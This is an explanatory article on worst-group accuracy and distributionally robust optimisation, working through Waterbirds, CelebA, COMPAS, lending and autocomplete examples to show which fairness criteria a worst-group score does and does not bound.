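# Worst-group accuracy and fairness: what robust training does and does not show about societal bias

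## What worst-group accuracy measures and what fairness claims assert

Worst-group accuracy is a machine-learning classifier's accuracy on whichever named group it classifies least accurately. If a model classifies 95% of men's photographs correctly and 80% of women's, its worst-group accuracy is 80%, however few women are in the test set. Researchers use this score to judge robust training, a family of methods that train a model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. Accuracy is relevant to only some complaints of unfairness, though a good score is easy to read as evidence that a model is fair because the groups are often men and women, or people of different races. People who call a system unfair may mean that it selects one group less often, that it makes a more harmful kind of mistake about that group, that it was trained on prejudiced records, or that an institution uses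 its output harmfully.

### Average error and worst-group error

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error over the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, (x, y) for an input and its label, P̂ for the training data, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, so a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in the average loss.

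Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a chosen set of possible distributions and minimises the worst expected error over that set. A lot depends on the set. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a very broad one produces pessimistic models that prepare for implausible data. They use group DRO instead, where the set contains only mixtures of groups that the researcher has named in advance. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups and can never exceed the loss on the worst of them, so the objective becomes

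$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

where P_g is the distribution of group g. For any given model, the inner step finds the group with the highest expected loss. The outer step picks the model for which that highest loss is lowest.

In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group. It starts with equal weights, then repeatedly measures the loss on each group, increases the weights of the groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Training requires a group label for every example, but using the model afterward does not. On small datasets, the weights can collapse onto a single hard group, and *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) adds a penalty to prevent this.

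Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds that shows why worst-group accuracy is worth measuring. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and made most backgrounds match the bird. The background is therefore spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that the correlation holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A cell is a group defined by both a label and an attribute, such as blond men in a dataset that labels hair colour and records gender. Waterbirds has four cells, one for each combination of bird type and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

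ERM performed roughly as this arithmetic predicts, with 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst cell. Switching to group DRO was not enough, because a large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and the average and worst-group objectives then barely differ. Worst-cell accuracy improved much more when Sagawa and colleagues also added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which kept the network from memorising everything. Group DRO then scored 84.6% in the worst cell, compared with 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty, and its average accuracy was also slightly higher.

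In this sense, robust training defends against distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If waterbirds on land become common, a model that relies on the background fails more often, while a model with low error in every cell does not. The same reasoning applies to medical records. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) treats patients with different combinations of tests as groups, and points out that the mix of groups in the training data reflects which tests doctors happened to order at the time. Adversarial robustness is a separate property, which requires a model to give the same answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to a single input, such as altering a few pixels.

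Worst-group accuracy does not require the groups to be social ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the main metric on five benchmarks, and only one of them, a collection of celebrity faces, involves a demographic attribute. The others concern bird backgrounds, artefacts in skin images, and the identity or colour of handwritten digits.

### What the fairness criteria compare

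Fairness criteria compare groups of people, and most compare something other than accuracy. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay and approves everyone with a positive prediction. Two groups apply, each with 100 people.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positive) | 40 | 10 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 10 | 10 |
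| Would default, approved (false positive) | 10 | 10 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 40 | 70 |

The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the predicted property, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among people who would repay, which is 80% in group A (40 of 50) and 50% in group B (10 of 20). The false positive rate is the approval rate among people who would default, which is 20% in group A and 12.5% in group B.

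Demographic parity, also called independence, requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The lender violates it by approving 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Equalised odds, also called separation, requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group, and it is also violated. Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction be equally likely to be right in each group. It fails too, because 80% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 50% in group B. Yet the model is right about 80 people in each group, so its worst-group accuracy across A and B equals its average accuracy.

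Changing a model to satisfy one fairness criterion may not make it satisfy another. Suppose the lender approves 16 of the 20 people in group B who would repay, and also 16 of the 80 who would default. Accuracy in group B is still 80%, and equalised odds now holds exactly. Predictive parity still fails, because only half of the approved applicants in group B would repay. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry explains, when base rates differ, as they do here, a model cannot satisfy both criteria unless it is perfectly accurate.

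That conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a Black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true, because ProPublica compared error rates while the defenders appealed to predictive parity. ProPublica also noted that the overall rate of mistakes was roughly the same for the two groups, so comparing accuracy would have shown almost no difference between them.

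### Where societal bias can sit

All of these criteria treat the recorded outcomes as correct and the prediction task as given. Societal bias is broader and includes any unjustified disadvantage to a social group that a system reproduces or creates through its labels, target, outputs or use. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science finds that bias can enter at every stage, from framing the problem to deployment. Four sources of bias matter for interpreting a worst-group score: the labels, the target, the choice of groups and the use of the output. Only some of them affect the measured error rate, and the bias they introduce does not always raise it.

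Label bias is systematic error in the recorded labels that differs between social groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who predicts reliability from the references of past managers, when those managers judge women more harshly than men for the same absences. In a hypothetical group of 100 women, 70 are reliable, but the managers rate only 55 of those 70 as reliable. If the test labels come from the same references, a model that reproduced the references exactly would score 100% on women, while a model that classified all 100 women correctly would score 85%. Worst-group accuracy on this test data would therefore give a reason to choose the model that reproduces the managers' prejudice.

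The labels can also correctly record the wrong thing. This happens when a model predicts a proxy target, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Developers of crime-prediction tools, for example, often use arrests because nobody has a full record of offences. Where police patrol one community more heavily, they arrest its members more often for the same conduct. A model may then predict arrests equally well for every racial group and still overstate how much crime the heavily policed group commits, which its error rate against arrest records would not reveal.

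Worst-group accuracy depends on how people are grouped. In the lender's table, it is 80% if the groups are A and B. If the groups are the table's four cells instead, it drops to 50%, the accuracy for people in group B who would repay, even though the model is the same. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products and found especially poor results for darker-skinned women. Grouping people only by sex would average those results with the results for lighter-skinned women and understate the failure.

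Finally, fairness depends on how the output is used. A false positive from a tool like COMPAS harms a person if it leads to prison, but may help the same person if it leads to an offer of support services, even though the confusion matrix is the same in both cases. Use also matters when the predictions are right. If past discrimination has left Black applicants with less wealth, a lender can predict repayment accurately, refuse them more often, and carry the old injustice into a new decision. Philosophers disagree about whether that is wrong and how much it should weigh against the lender's other reasons, and a lower error rate would not settle this moral question.

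### How research runs the two ideas together

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. In an appendix on fairness, they say that a model that relies on spurious features is likely to serve groups unequally, which is a particular concern when the groups reflect race or gender. They add that the metrics used in this literature, including worst-group accuracy, "can be interpreted as a measure of fairness".

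Whether a gain in worst-group accuracy can be interpreted as a gain in fairness depends on what the groups are, as the paper's own experiments show. One of its four datasets contains human faces, with a correlation between age and gender. The others contain birds, cats and dogs, and assorted objects. The paper's improved training method raised worst-group accuracy by 21.14% in relative terms on Waterbirds and by 3.81% on the faces. The larger gain is not a gain in fairness, because the groups in Waterbirds consist of bird images.

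The same appendix defines another measure, group risk disparity, as the absolute difference between a model's excess error on the majority and on the minority, and equates a value of zero with perfect fairness. This measures the gap between groups, whereas worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on one group and 70% accurate on another. Lowering the first group's accuracy to 70% closes the gap but leaves worst-group accuracy unchanged. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down, and Birhane reports that fairness methods often reach parity this way. One advantage of worst-group accuracy is that levelling down does not improve it.

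Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, go further than Liu and colleagues and define fairness as the highest possible worst-group accuracy, following the philosopher John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off. Their abstract describes fairness a little differently, as methods working comparably well for different societal groups. If one group remains far harder to predict than the rest whatever the training method, a model can achieve the highest possible worst-group accuracy without working comparably well for all groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) also classifies group DRO as robust optimisation for group fairness.

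Worst-group performance can be a fairness criterion in its own right. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) list max-min fairness, which minimises the error of the worst group, alongside demographic parity and equalised odds, as notions that capture different things. They include Waterbirds in their benchmark for continuity with earlier work, but caution that such datasets may be too simple to reflect real fairness problems.

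Robustness and fairness are also mathematically related. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that demographic parity holds exactly when the overall rate of positive predictions stays constant as the mix of groups changes. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from zero to 100%. Demographic parity is therefore a form of robustness to group shift, but it requires a constant rate of positive predictions, whereas group DRO limits the loss. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, connect equalised odds to a different form of robustness, but only under assumptions about how the label and the social attribute produce the input. They add that robustness and fairness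 often have distinct motivations, with robustness aimed at good performance on unfamiliar data and fairness at non-discrimination.

Worst-group accuracy corresponds to one fairness claim, that no named group receives worse predictions than it must. Whether a high score also supports other conclusions about how a model treats people depends on the labels, the prediction target, the groups and how the model is used. The same score may well support different conclusions for a dataset of celebrity faces, a hospital and a city welfare office.

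## What distributional robustness guarantees, shown by an autocomplete experiment

A model with 5% error overall can be wrong half the time about a group that makes up 10% of the population, if all its mistakes fall on that group. Group DRO would guard against this, but it needs group labels for its training data, and many online services do not know their users' race or dialect. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proved that another form of DRO can limit the loss of every group above a minimum size without group labels. They then tested it on an autocomplete system, which suggests the next word as a person types.

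### How average-loss training drives users away

Many services retrain their models on data from their current users. People who get poor results tend to leave, and the next model then trains on fewer examples from people like them. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this loop with one equation:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal{R}_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Here λ_k is the expected number of users from group k in round t, R_k is the group's expected loss under the current model, ν is the fraction of users who stay when the loss is at that level, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

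Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users per round, and users quit at a rate equal to the model's error, which is 10% for group A and 40% for group B. Each group stops growing when departures equal arrivals, at 10,000 users for group A and 2,500 for group B, so group B then supplies only a fifth of the data. If the two groups need different predictions, ERM on this data will favour group A more strongly, group B's error will rise, and more of its members will leave.

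The loop can start even when the model serves both groups about equally well. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and ERM improved accuracy for the larger group while reducing it for the smaller one. After 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data. The simulated groups were in sharp conflict, because the best straight-line classifier for one was right only half the time on the other. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equal treatment is unstable under ERM when reducing one group's loss raises the other's enough and users are sensitive enough to loss. Such a disparity may never develop between groups whose needs largely agree.

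A simpler problem, also from the paper, shows why ERM favours the larger group so heavily. A model must output a single number for all users. The right answer is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%, and the loss is the distance from the right answer. Predicting −1 gives an average loss of 0.2, while predicting 0 gives an average loss of 1. ERM therefore gives −1, which leaves the minority with a loss of 2, and it would do so even with a split of 51% to 49%. Minimising the worst group's loss gives 0, where both groups have a loss of 1.

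### A bound that needs no group labels

Hashimoto and colleagues treat the data distribution P as a mixture of unknown groups, where group k has distribution P_k and makes up a share α_k of the population. Their version of DRO considers every distribution Q within a certain distance of P. They measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P) = \int \left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2 dP$$

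The ratio dQ/dP is how many times more common an example is under Q than under P. The uncertainty set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most r, a number called the radius, and the robust loss is the highest expected loss over that set:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \sup\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))] \;:\; D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)\le r\,\Big\}$$

The main result is that, for every model θ and every group k,

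$$\mathcal{R}_k(\theta) \le \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r_k), \qquad r_k = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_k}-1\right)^2$$

If a minority group makes up 10% of the population, a distribution containing only that group makes its examples at most ten times as common as before. The divergence is then at most (10 − 1)², or 81, so this distribution belongs to the uncertainty set of radius 81. The robust loss is the worst expected loss over the whole set, so it is at least as high as the group's own loss. The designer doesn't need to know who belongs to the group, and only has to choose a minimum share, α_min, that no group falls below and minimise the robust loss at the matching radius.

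Training needs only a small change to standard methods. The program minimises the average squared amount by which each example's loss exceeds a chosen threshold η. Examples with losses below η contribute nothing, and those with losses far above it count heavily. In the problem with answers at −1 and +1, this change moves the prediction from −1 to nearly 0.

The robust loss is an upper bound that can be far above any real group's loss. For the earlier model with 5% error, a distribution made up only of its mistakes makes each mistake 20 times as common, and its divergence from P is 19, well inside the radius of 81. The robust error is therefore 100%, although a 10% group's error can be at most 50% when only 5% of the population is misclassified. The radius is also larger than necessary. A 10% group that shares no examples with the rest of the population has a divergence of only 9, and a radius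 of 81 covers such groups down to about 1.2% of the population. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose when the loss counts mistakes. It is tighter when people in the same group have similar losses. If a well-served group contains a few very difficult cases, training may concentrate on those cases instead of on a group with high losses throughout.

The theorem bounds expected loss against the recorded labels, so a group can have a low bound and still suffer if label bias has made those labels wrong. It assumes that the group makes up at least α_min of the population that supplies the data, so it does not protect people who never use the service. It also applies to the true distribution, while a real training set is only a sample from it. To extend the guarantee over many rounds, Hashimoto and colleagues also assume that each group makes up a large enough share of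 newcomers and that the robust loss stays low enough to keep the group's members from leaving too quickly. They concede that the second condition is hard to verify in practice.

### Retyping tweets in two dialects

For the autocomplete experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues used tweets from two estimated demographic groups, African Americans and white Americans. They call the groups' dialects African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained ten simple models that predict the next word from the previous one, five with ERM and five with DRO. The training data contained 366,361 tweets, and the share in African-American English was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, depending on the model.

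The researchers then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in an assigned dialect on an on-screen keyboard, with one of the models offering suggestions. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Each combination of model and dialect had 50 workers, for a total of 1,000. Running a live service for many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers put the survey answers into their equation and simulated how the user base would change.

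With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English. If the minority group kept those retention rates and gained 1,000 new users each round, it would settle at about 6,700 users under DRO, twice the 3,300 it would reach under ERM.

The experiment is good evidence that DRO can improve service for text in a minority dialect. It is weaker evidence about the people who speak that dialect, because the researchers assigned workers to dialects instead of recruiting them by how they speak. Nobody left a service, either. The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so satisfaction did not track the training loss exactly.

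Autocomplete also suits the method because the recorded label, the word the tweet's author typed, is very close to what a user wants the system to predict. Hashimoto and colleagues say that their approach is unsuitable for classifiers used in loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the high-loss groups that DRO finds may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered historical discrimination. They also warn that noisy or malicious examples can look like a minority group, since both have high loss. Classical robust statistics would discard such outliers, whereas DRO gives them more weight.

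### When the groups are known but their data are uncertain

Later work on income data shows how poorly DRO without group labels can perform on the groups that people care about. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the Adult dataset, which records the characteristics of 47,621 people and whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided these people into six groups by race (white, Black or other) and income bracket. The training data gave every education level equal weight, while the test data kept the original mix.

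| Training method | Mean accuracy over the six cells | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55% | 8% |
| DRO without group labels | 52% | 3% |
| Group DRO | 70% | 56% |
| Group DRO with uncertainty inside each group | 71% | 61% |

DRO without group labels did worse than ERM on both measures. In both cases, accuracy was close to 100% in the best cell and close to zero in the worst, as it would be if a model predicted a low income for almost everyone. The experiment shows that robustness to changes around the whole population does not necessarily help a small cell. It does not contradict the bound in the autocomplete paper, because this version of DRO uses a different measure of distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution's data points must move, on average, to match another's, so the uncertainty set includes altered examples as well as reweighted ones.

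Konti and colleagues designed the method in the last row for cases where group membership is known but the training data may misrepresent what each group will look like later. For each training example, the program searches for a slightly altered version that has a higher loss, subject to a penalty for changing the example too much. Training then proceeds as in group DRO, using the losses on the altered examples. The gain over group DRO in the table is modest, given that worst-cell accuracy varied by about four to six points across ten runs. The gap widened when the researchers varied the share of highly educated people in the test data between 10% and 90%. Group DRO then scored about 40% to 45% in the worst cell, against 60% to 63% for their method.

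Uncertainty about who belongs to which group is a different problem. Konti and colleagues credit Ghosal and Li (2023) with an approach that replaces fixed group labels with probabilities of membership. A service that guesses its users' dialect from their writing would face both kinds of uncertainty, because some guesses would be wrong and people's language would change.

### Robust training as reweighted data

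*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) shows that using DRO to improve results for a minority is nearly equivalent to rebalancing the training data. Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum of a DRO problem over a finite set of groups is a stationary point of ordinary training on some weighted mixture of those groups. A stationary point is a parameter setting where the slope of the loss is zero.

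If no small change to a model can reduce its worst-group loss, some mixture of the groups' losses must have zero slope at that model. Otherwise, some small change would lower every group's loss at once, including the worst group's. Słowik and Bottou extend this result to infinite sets of distributions under some technical conditions. When the losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, every point of zero slope is a true minimum of the mixture. For neural networks, such a point could even be a local maximum, though Słowik and Bottou expect this to matter little in very large networks.

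Reweighting changes how much each example counts but not its label, so DRO over named groups cannot correct an error that appears in all of a group's records.

The converse result needs a more general version of group DRO, with a calibration constant c_g for each group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))] - c_g\Big\}$$

Only a group's loss above its constant counts against the model. Słowik and Bottou prove that a local minimum of training on any mixture of the groups is also a local minimum of this calibrated problem if each group's constant equals its loss at that point. Ordinary ERM trains on one such mixture, so an ERM model that neglects a minority also solves a calibrated DRO problem in which the minority's constant is high. We therefore learn little from a developer's use of DRO unless the developer also discloses the constants.

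In their illustration, a single linear classifier is used for a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. ERM classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO achieves 83% and 82%. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), reports that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%. Those figures match an average that weights the two groups equally. The majority loses 14 points and the minority gains 24, so accuracy over the whole population would rise only if the minority made up more than about 37% of it. With a 10% minority, accuracy would fall from about 93% to 83%.

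Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on the calibration constants. Suppose that the lowest error a model can reach when trained for one group alone is 5% for group A and 20% for group B, perhaps because group B's recordings come from worse microphones. A developer can choose between two shared models:

| | Error in group A | Error in group B | Worst error | Largest excess over the group's own best |
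|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 18% | 21% | 21% | 13 points |
| Model 2 | 7% | 23% | 23% | 3 points |

With equal constants, DRO selects model 1, which greatly increases group A's error to reduce group B's by two points. If each constant is the group's own best error, DRO selects model 2. Using those constants, however, means accepting group B's 15-point disadvantage as a fact about the task. There is no mathematical way to decide whether to accept it, and Słowik and Bottou say that what counts as acceptable depends on the problem and can cause difficult controversies.

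Słowik and Bottou advise developers to first identify the groups at risk and find the best performance that the chosen type of model can reach for each group separately, using data from other groups where that helps. If the developers judge any of these results unacceptable, DRO won't help, because a shared model cannot do better for a group than the best model built for that group alone. They should instead find out why performance is poor, and may need to collect better data. Once the separate results are acceptable, DRO can produce one model that comes close to all of them. Słowik and Bottou then recommend an experimental release, with a check of the worst-predicted examples for at-risk groups that the developers missed.

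### Rawls and the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues also give a moral reason for minimising the worst group's loss. They treat accuracy as a resource to distribute and appeal to Rawls's difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls argued that this arrangement would also be stable, because the worst-off would have reason to support it. The autocomplete simulation has a similar kind of stability, because users who get acceptable suggestions keep using the service.

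However, Rawls was ranking people's prospects in life. He applied the difference principle to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and was concerned with goods such as income and wealth. Error rates can rank people quite differently. If a speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong for well-paid foreign executives and 15% wrong for poor speakers of a regional dialect, worst-group training would prioritise the executives. Rawls also did not recommend maximising the minimum as a general rule for uncertain choices. He defended it for a choice that is irrevocable and has very high stakes, whereas a person can turn autocomplete off.

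Other critics accept the comparison but reject the principle. Egalitarians object that it tolerates large gaps. It ranks a system with 99% accuracy for one group and 80% for another above a system with 79% for both, even if employers come to expect the performance that only the first group gets. Utilitarians object that it can add more loss than it removes. In the problem with answers at −1 and +1, moving the prediction to 0 adds one unit of loss for each person in the 90% majority and removes one unit for each person in the 10% minority. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the standard criticisms of Rawls, including the charge of extreme risk aversion, also apply to their argument, and they do not try to settle that debate.

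The best reply is a narrower argument that doesn't claim to apply Rawls's whole theory. People choosing an autocomplete system without knowing which dialect they would speak would have good reason to care about the worst-served dialect, because accurate suggestions are nearly all the system offers them. The same seems true of speech recognition and translation. It is much less true of lending, where accuracy mainly benefits the lender and a correct prediction may harm the applicant. A worst-group objective for loans would have to replace error with a measure of how each decision affects the applicant, and someone would have to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a loan the borrower cannot repay.

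## Which fairness criteria worst-group accuracy bounds in a face dataset

A worst-group score is more informative about fairness when the groups divide people by label as well as by social attribute. The usual test case is CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as gender and hair colour. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues used it to train models to predict whether the person in a photograph is blond. Gender and hair colour define four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men.

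### Blond men in CelebA

Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Most blond people in the dataset are women, so a model can use gender to predict hair color, as it can use the background to predict bird type in Waterbirds. It can misclassify every blond man and lose little average accuracy.

In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data. ERM reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 25.0% on blond men (45 of the 180 in the test set). Group DRO reached 88.3% on its worst group, so it classified at least 159 of the blond men correctly. Its average accuracy was 91.8%, which means roughly 560 more errors than ERM across the 19,962 test images.

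As on Waterbirds, group DRO's advantage over ERM depended on keeping the network from memorising its training data. When training continued until the fit was almost perfect, both methods had 41.1% accuracy in the worst cell.

Scores have risen little since. With more tuning, Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.9%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, report 91.4% for a method that also penalises a network for relying on features that separate women from men with the same hair colour. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, report 89.2%, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, report 89.3%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test set has only 180 blond men and one photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a point.

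The newer methods improve more clearly in how few group labels they need. Both 2026 methods use group labels only for a separate validation set, while group DRO uses them for every training image. The benefit of robust training also depends on the baseline, because researchers train and select their ERM models differently. ERM scores 62.6% in the comparison by Park and colleagues and 30.6% in the one by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, so group DRO leads by 26 points in the first and 58 in the second.

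### How accuracy in every cell limits error-rate gaps

For a yes-or-no prediction, accuracy in the four cells gives the same information as the rates that equalised odds compares. Accuracy on blond men is the true positive rate for men, and accuracy on non-blond men is one minus their false positive rate. Suppose that accuracy is at least 1 − ε in every cell. Then for each gender g,

$$1-\varepsilon \le \mathrm{TPR}_g \le 1, \qquad 0 \le \mathrm{FPR}_g \le \varepsilon$$

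The true positive rates for women and men both lie in an interval of width ε, so they differ by at most ε. The same is true of the false positive rates.

The group DRO model has 88.3% accuracy in its worst cell, so neither gap can exceed 11.7 points on the test set. For the ERM model, whose worst-cell accuracy is 25.0%, the limit is 75 points. The improvement in worst-cell accuracy therefore supports a fairness claim, but only relative to the recorded labels, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as inconsistent and partly inaccurate.

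The bound holds for any training method and any base rates. It also holds if the proportions of the cells change, as long as the photographs within each cell stay similar.

A model can satisfy equalised odds without having high accuracy in any cell. For example, a model that labels each photograph by a fair coin flip has true and false positive rates of 50% in every group. Enforcing equalised odds can also reduce worst-group accuracy. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines a method that adjusts a model's decision thresholds to meet the criterion. Accuracy in the worst intersectional group, one defined by a combination of social attributes, fell by 13.3 points on average. Balanced accuracy, the mean of a group's true positive and true negative rates, fell by only 3.2 points. Much of the larger drop therefore came from a change in the balance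 between false positives and false negatives, and the model's ability to tell the classes apart declined much less.

### Why grouping by gender alone is not enough

The bound fails if the groups are just women and men. Of the 7,715 men in the CelebA test set, 7,535 are not blond. A model that never classifies a man as blond is therefore 97.7% accurate on men, even though it misclassifies all 180 blond men.

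Suppose the same model is 93% accurate on women, with a true positive rate of 90% for blond hair. Women are then the worst group by gender, so worst-group accuracy is 93%. Group DRO with men and women as its groups would give extra weight to women, although the true positive rate for men is zero.

The base rate explains how much a group's overall accuracy can hide. If accuracy in group g is at least 1 − ε, then the people it misclassifies make up at most a share ε of the group. All of them could be people who have the predicted property, or all of them could be people who lack it. With p_g for the base rate, this gives

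$$1-\mathrm{TPR}_g \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p_g}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-p_g}$$

Only 2.3% of the men in the test set are blond, so a model could misclassify every blond man and still be 97.7% accurate on men. Its accuracy on men would have to reach about 99.7% to guarantee that it recognises 88.3% of the blond ones. Accuracy on men bounds their false positive rate much more tightly, because nearly all the men are non-blond.

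Hidden errors in a rare class matter more when the class is a disease. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes a hypothetical medical model that is 85% accurate in each of three demographic groups, but whose errors lead to needless referrals in one group and life-threatening misdiagnoses in another. Measuring accuracy separately for each diagnosis would reveal this difference.

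### How often a "blond" prediction is right

Accuracy in groups split by label does not determine how reliable a positive prediction is. Suppose a model is 88.3% accurate in all four cells. Its true positive rate is then 88.3% and its false positive rate 11.7% for both genders, so equalised odds holds exactly. Applying these rates to the number of test images that Yazdan Parast and colleagues list for each cell gives the following results.

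| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 2,480 | 180 |
| Non-blond | 9,767 | 7,535 |
| Base rate | 20.2% | 2.3% |
| Blond people the model calls blond | 2,190 | 159 |
| Non-blond people the model calls blond | 1,143 | 882 |
| Share the model calls blond | 27.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of "blond" predictions that are right | 65.7% | 15.3% |

The model violates predictive parity because about two-thirds of the women it labels blond are actually blond, compared with fewer than one in six of the men. It also labels women blond twice as often as men, which violates demographic parity.

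Bayes' rule gives the reliability of a positive prediction in group g:

$$\mathrm{PPV}_g = \frac{p_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g}{p_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-p_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g}$$

A group's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its members tagged as blond who are blond. Non-blond men outnumber blond men by about 42 to 1, compared with about 4 to 1 among women, so even a modest false positive rate among men produces far more wrong blond tags than right ones.

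On this test set, 65.7% and 15.3% are the lowest values possible with a worst-cell accuracy of 88.3%. An actual model may do better, since it can be more accurate in other cells than in its worst one. The group DRO model that scored 88.3% in its worst cell was 91.8% accurate on average.

If accuracy on non-blond men in the example rises to 98.9% and the other three cells stay at 88.3%, the model makes only 83 false "blond" predictions for men, and its "blond" predictions are right 65.7% of the time for both genders. Predictive parity then holds, but equalised odds fails because the false positive rate is 11.7% for women and 1.1% for men. Worst-cell accuracy is 88.3% in both versions, so it does not determine which of these two criteria a model meets.

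Predictive parity matters most when someone acts on positive predictions without knowing whether they are correct. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that people who work on predictive policing already use the quantity it compares across groups, which they call the "hit rate", and that it corresponds to the click-through rate in online advertising. If police searches of one group turn up evidence less often, a larger share of the people they search in that group are innocent.

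### The conflict between fairness criteria

Better training cannot generally remove the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPV}_g}{1-\mathrm{PPV}_g} = \frac{p_g}{1-p_g}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_g}{\mathrm{FPR}_g}$$

Equalised odds gives both groups the same ratio of true to false positive rates, and predictive parity gives them the same precision. Precision depends only on that ratio and the base rate, so if both criteria hold, the groups must have equal base rates.

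The argument assumes that the model makes some correct positive predictions and some false ones. A model with no false positives can satisfy both criteria whatever the base rates, as long as it correctly identifies the same share of positives in each group. If negative predictions must also be equally reliable in each group, a useful model can meet all the criteria when base rates differ only if it makes no errors.

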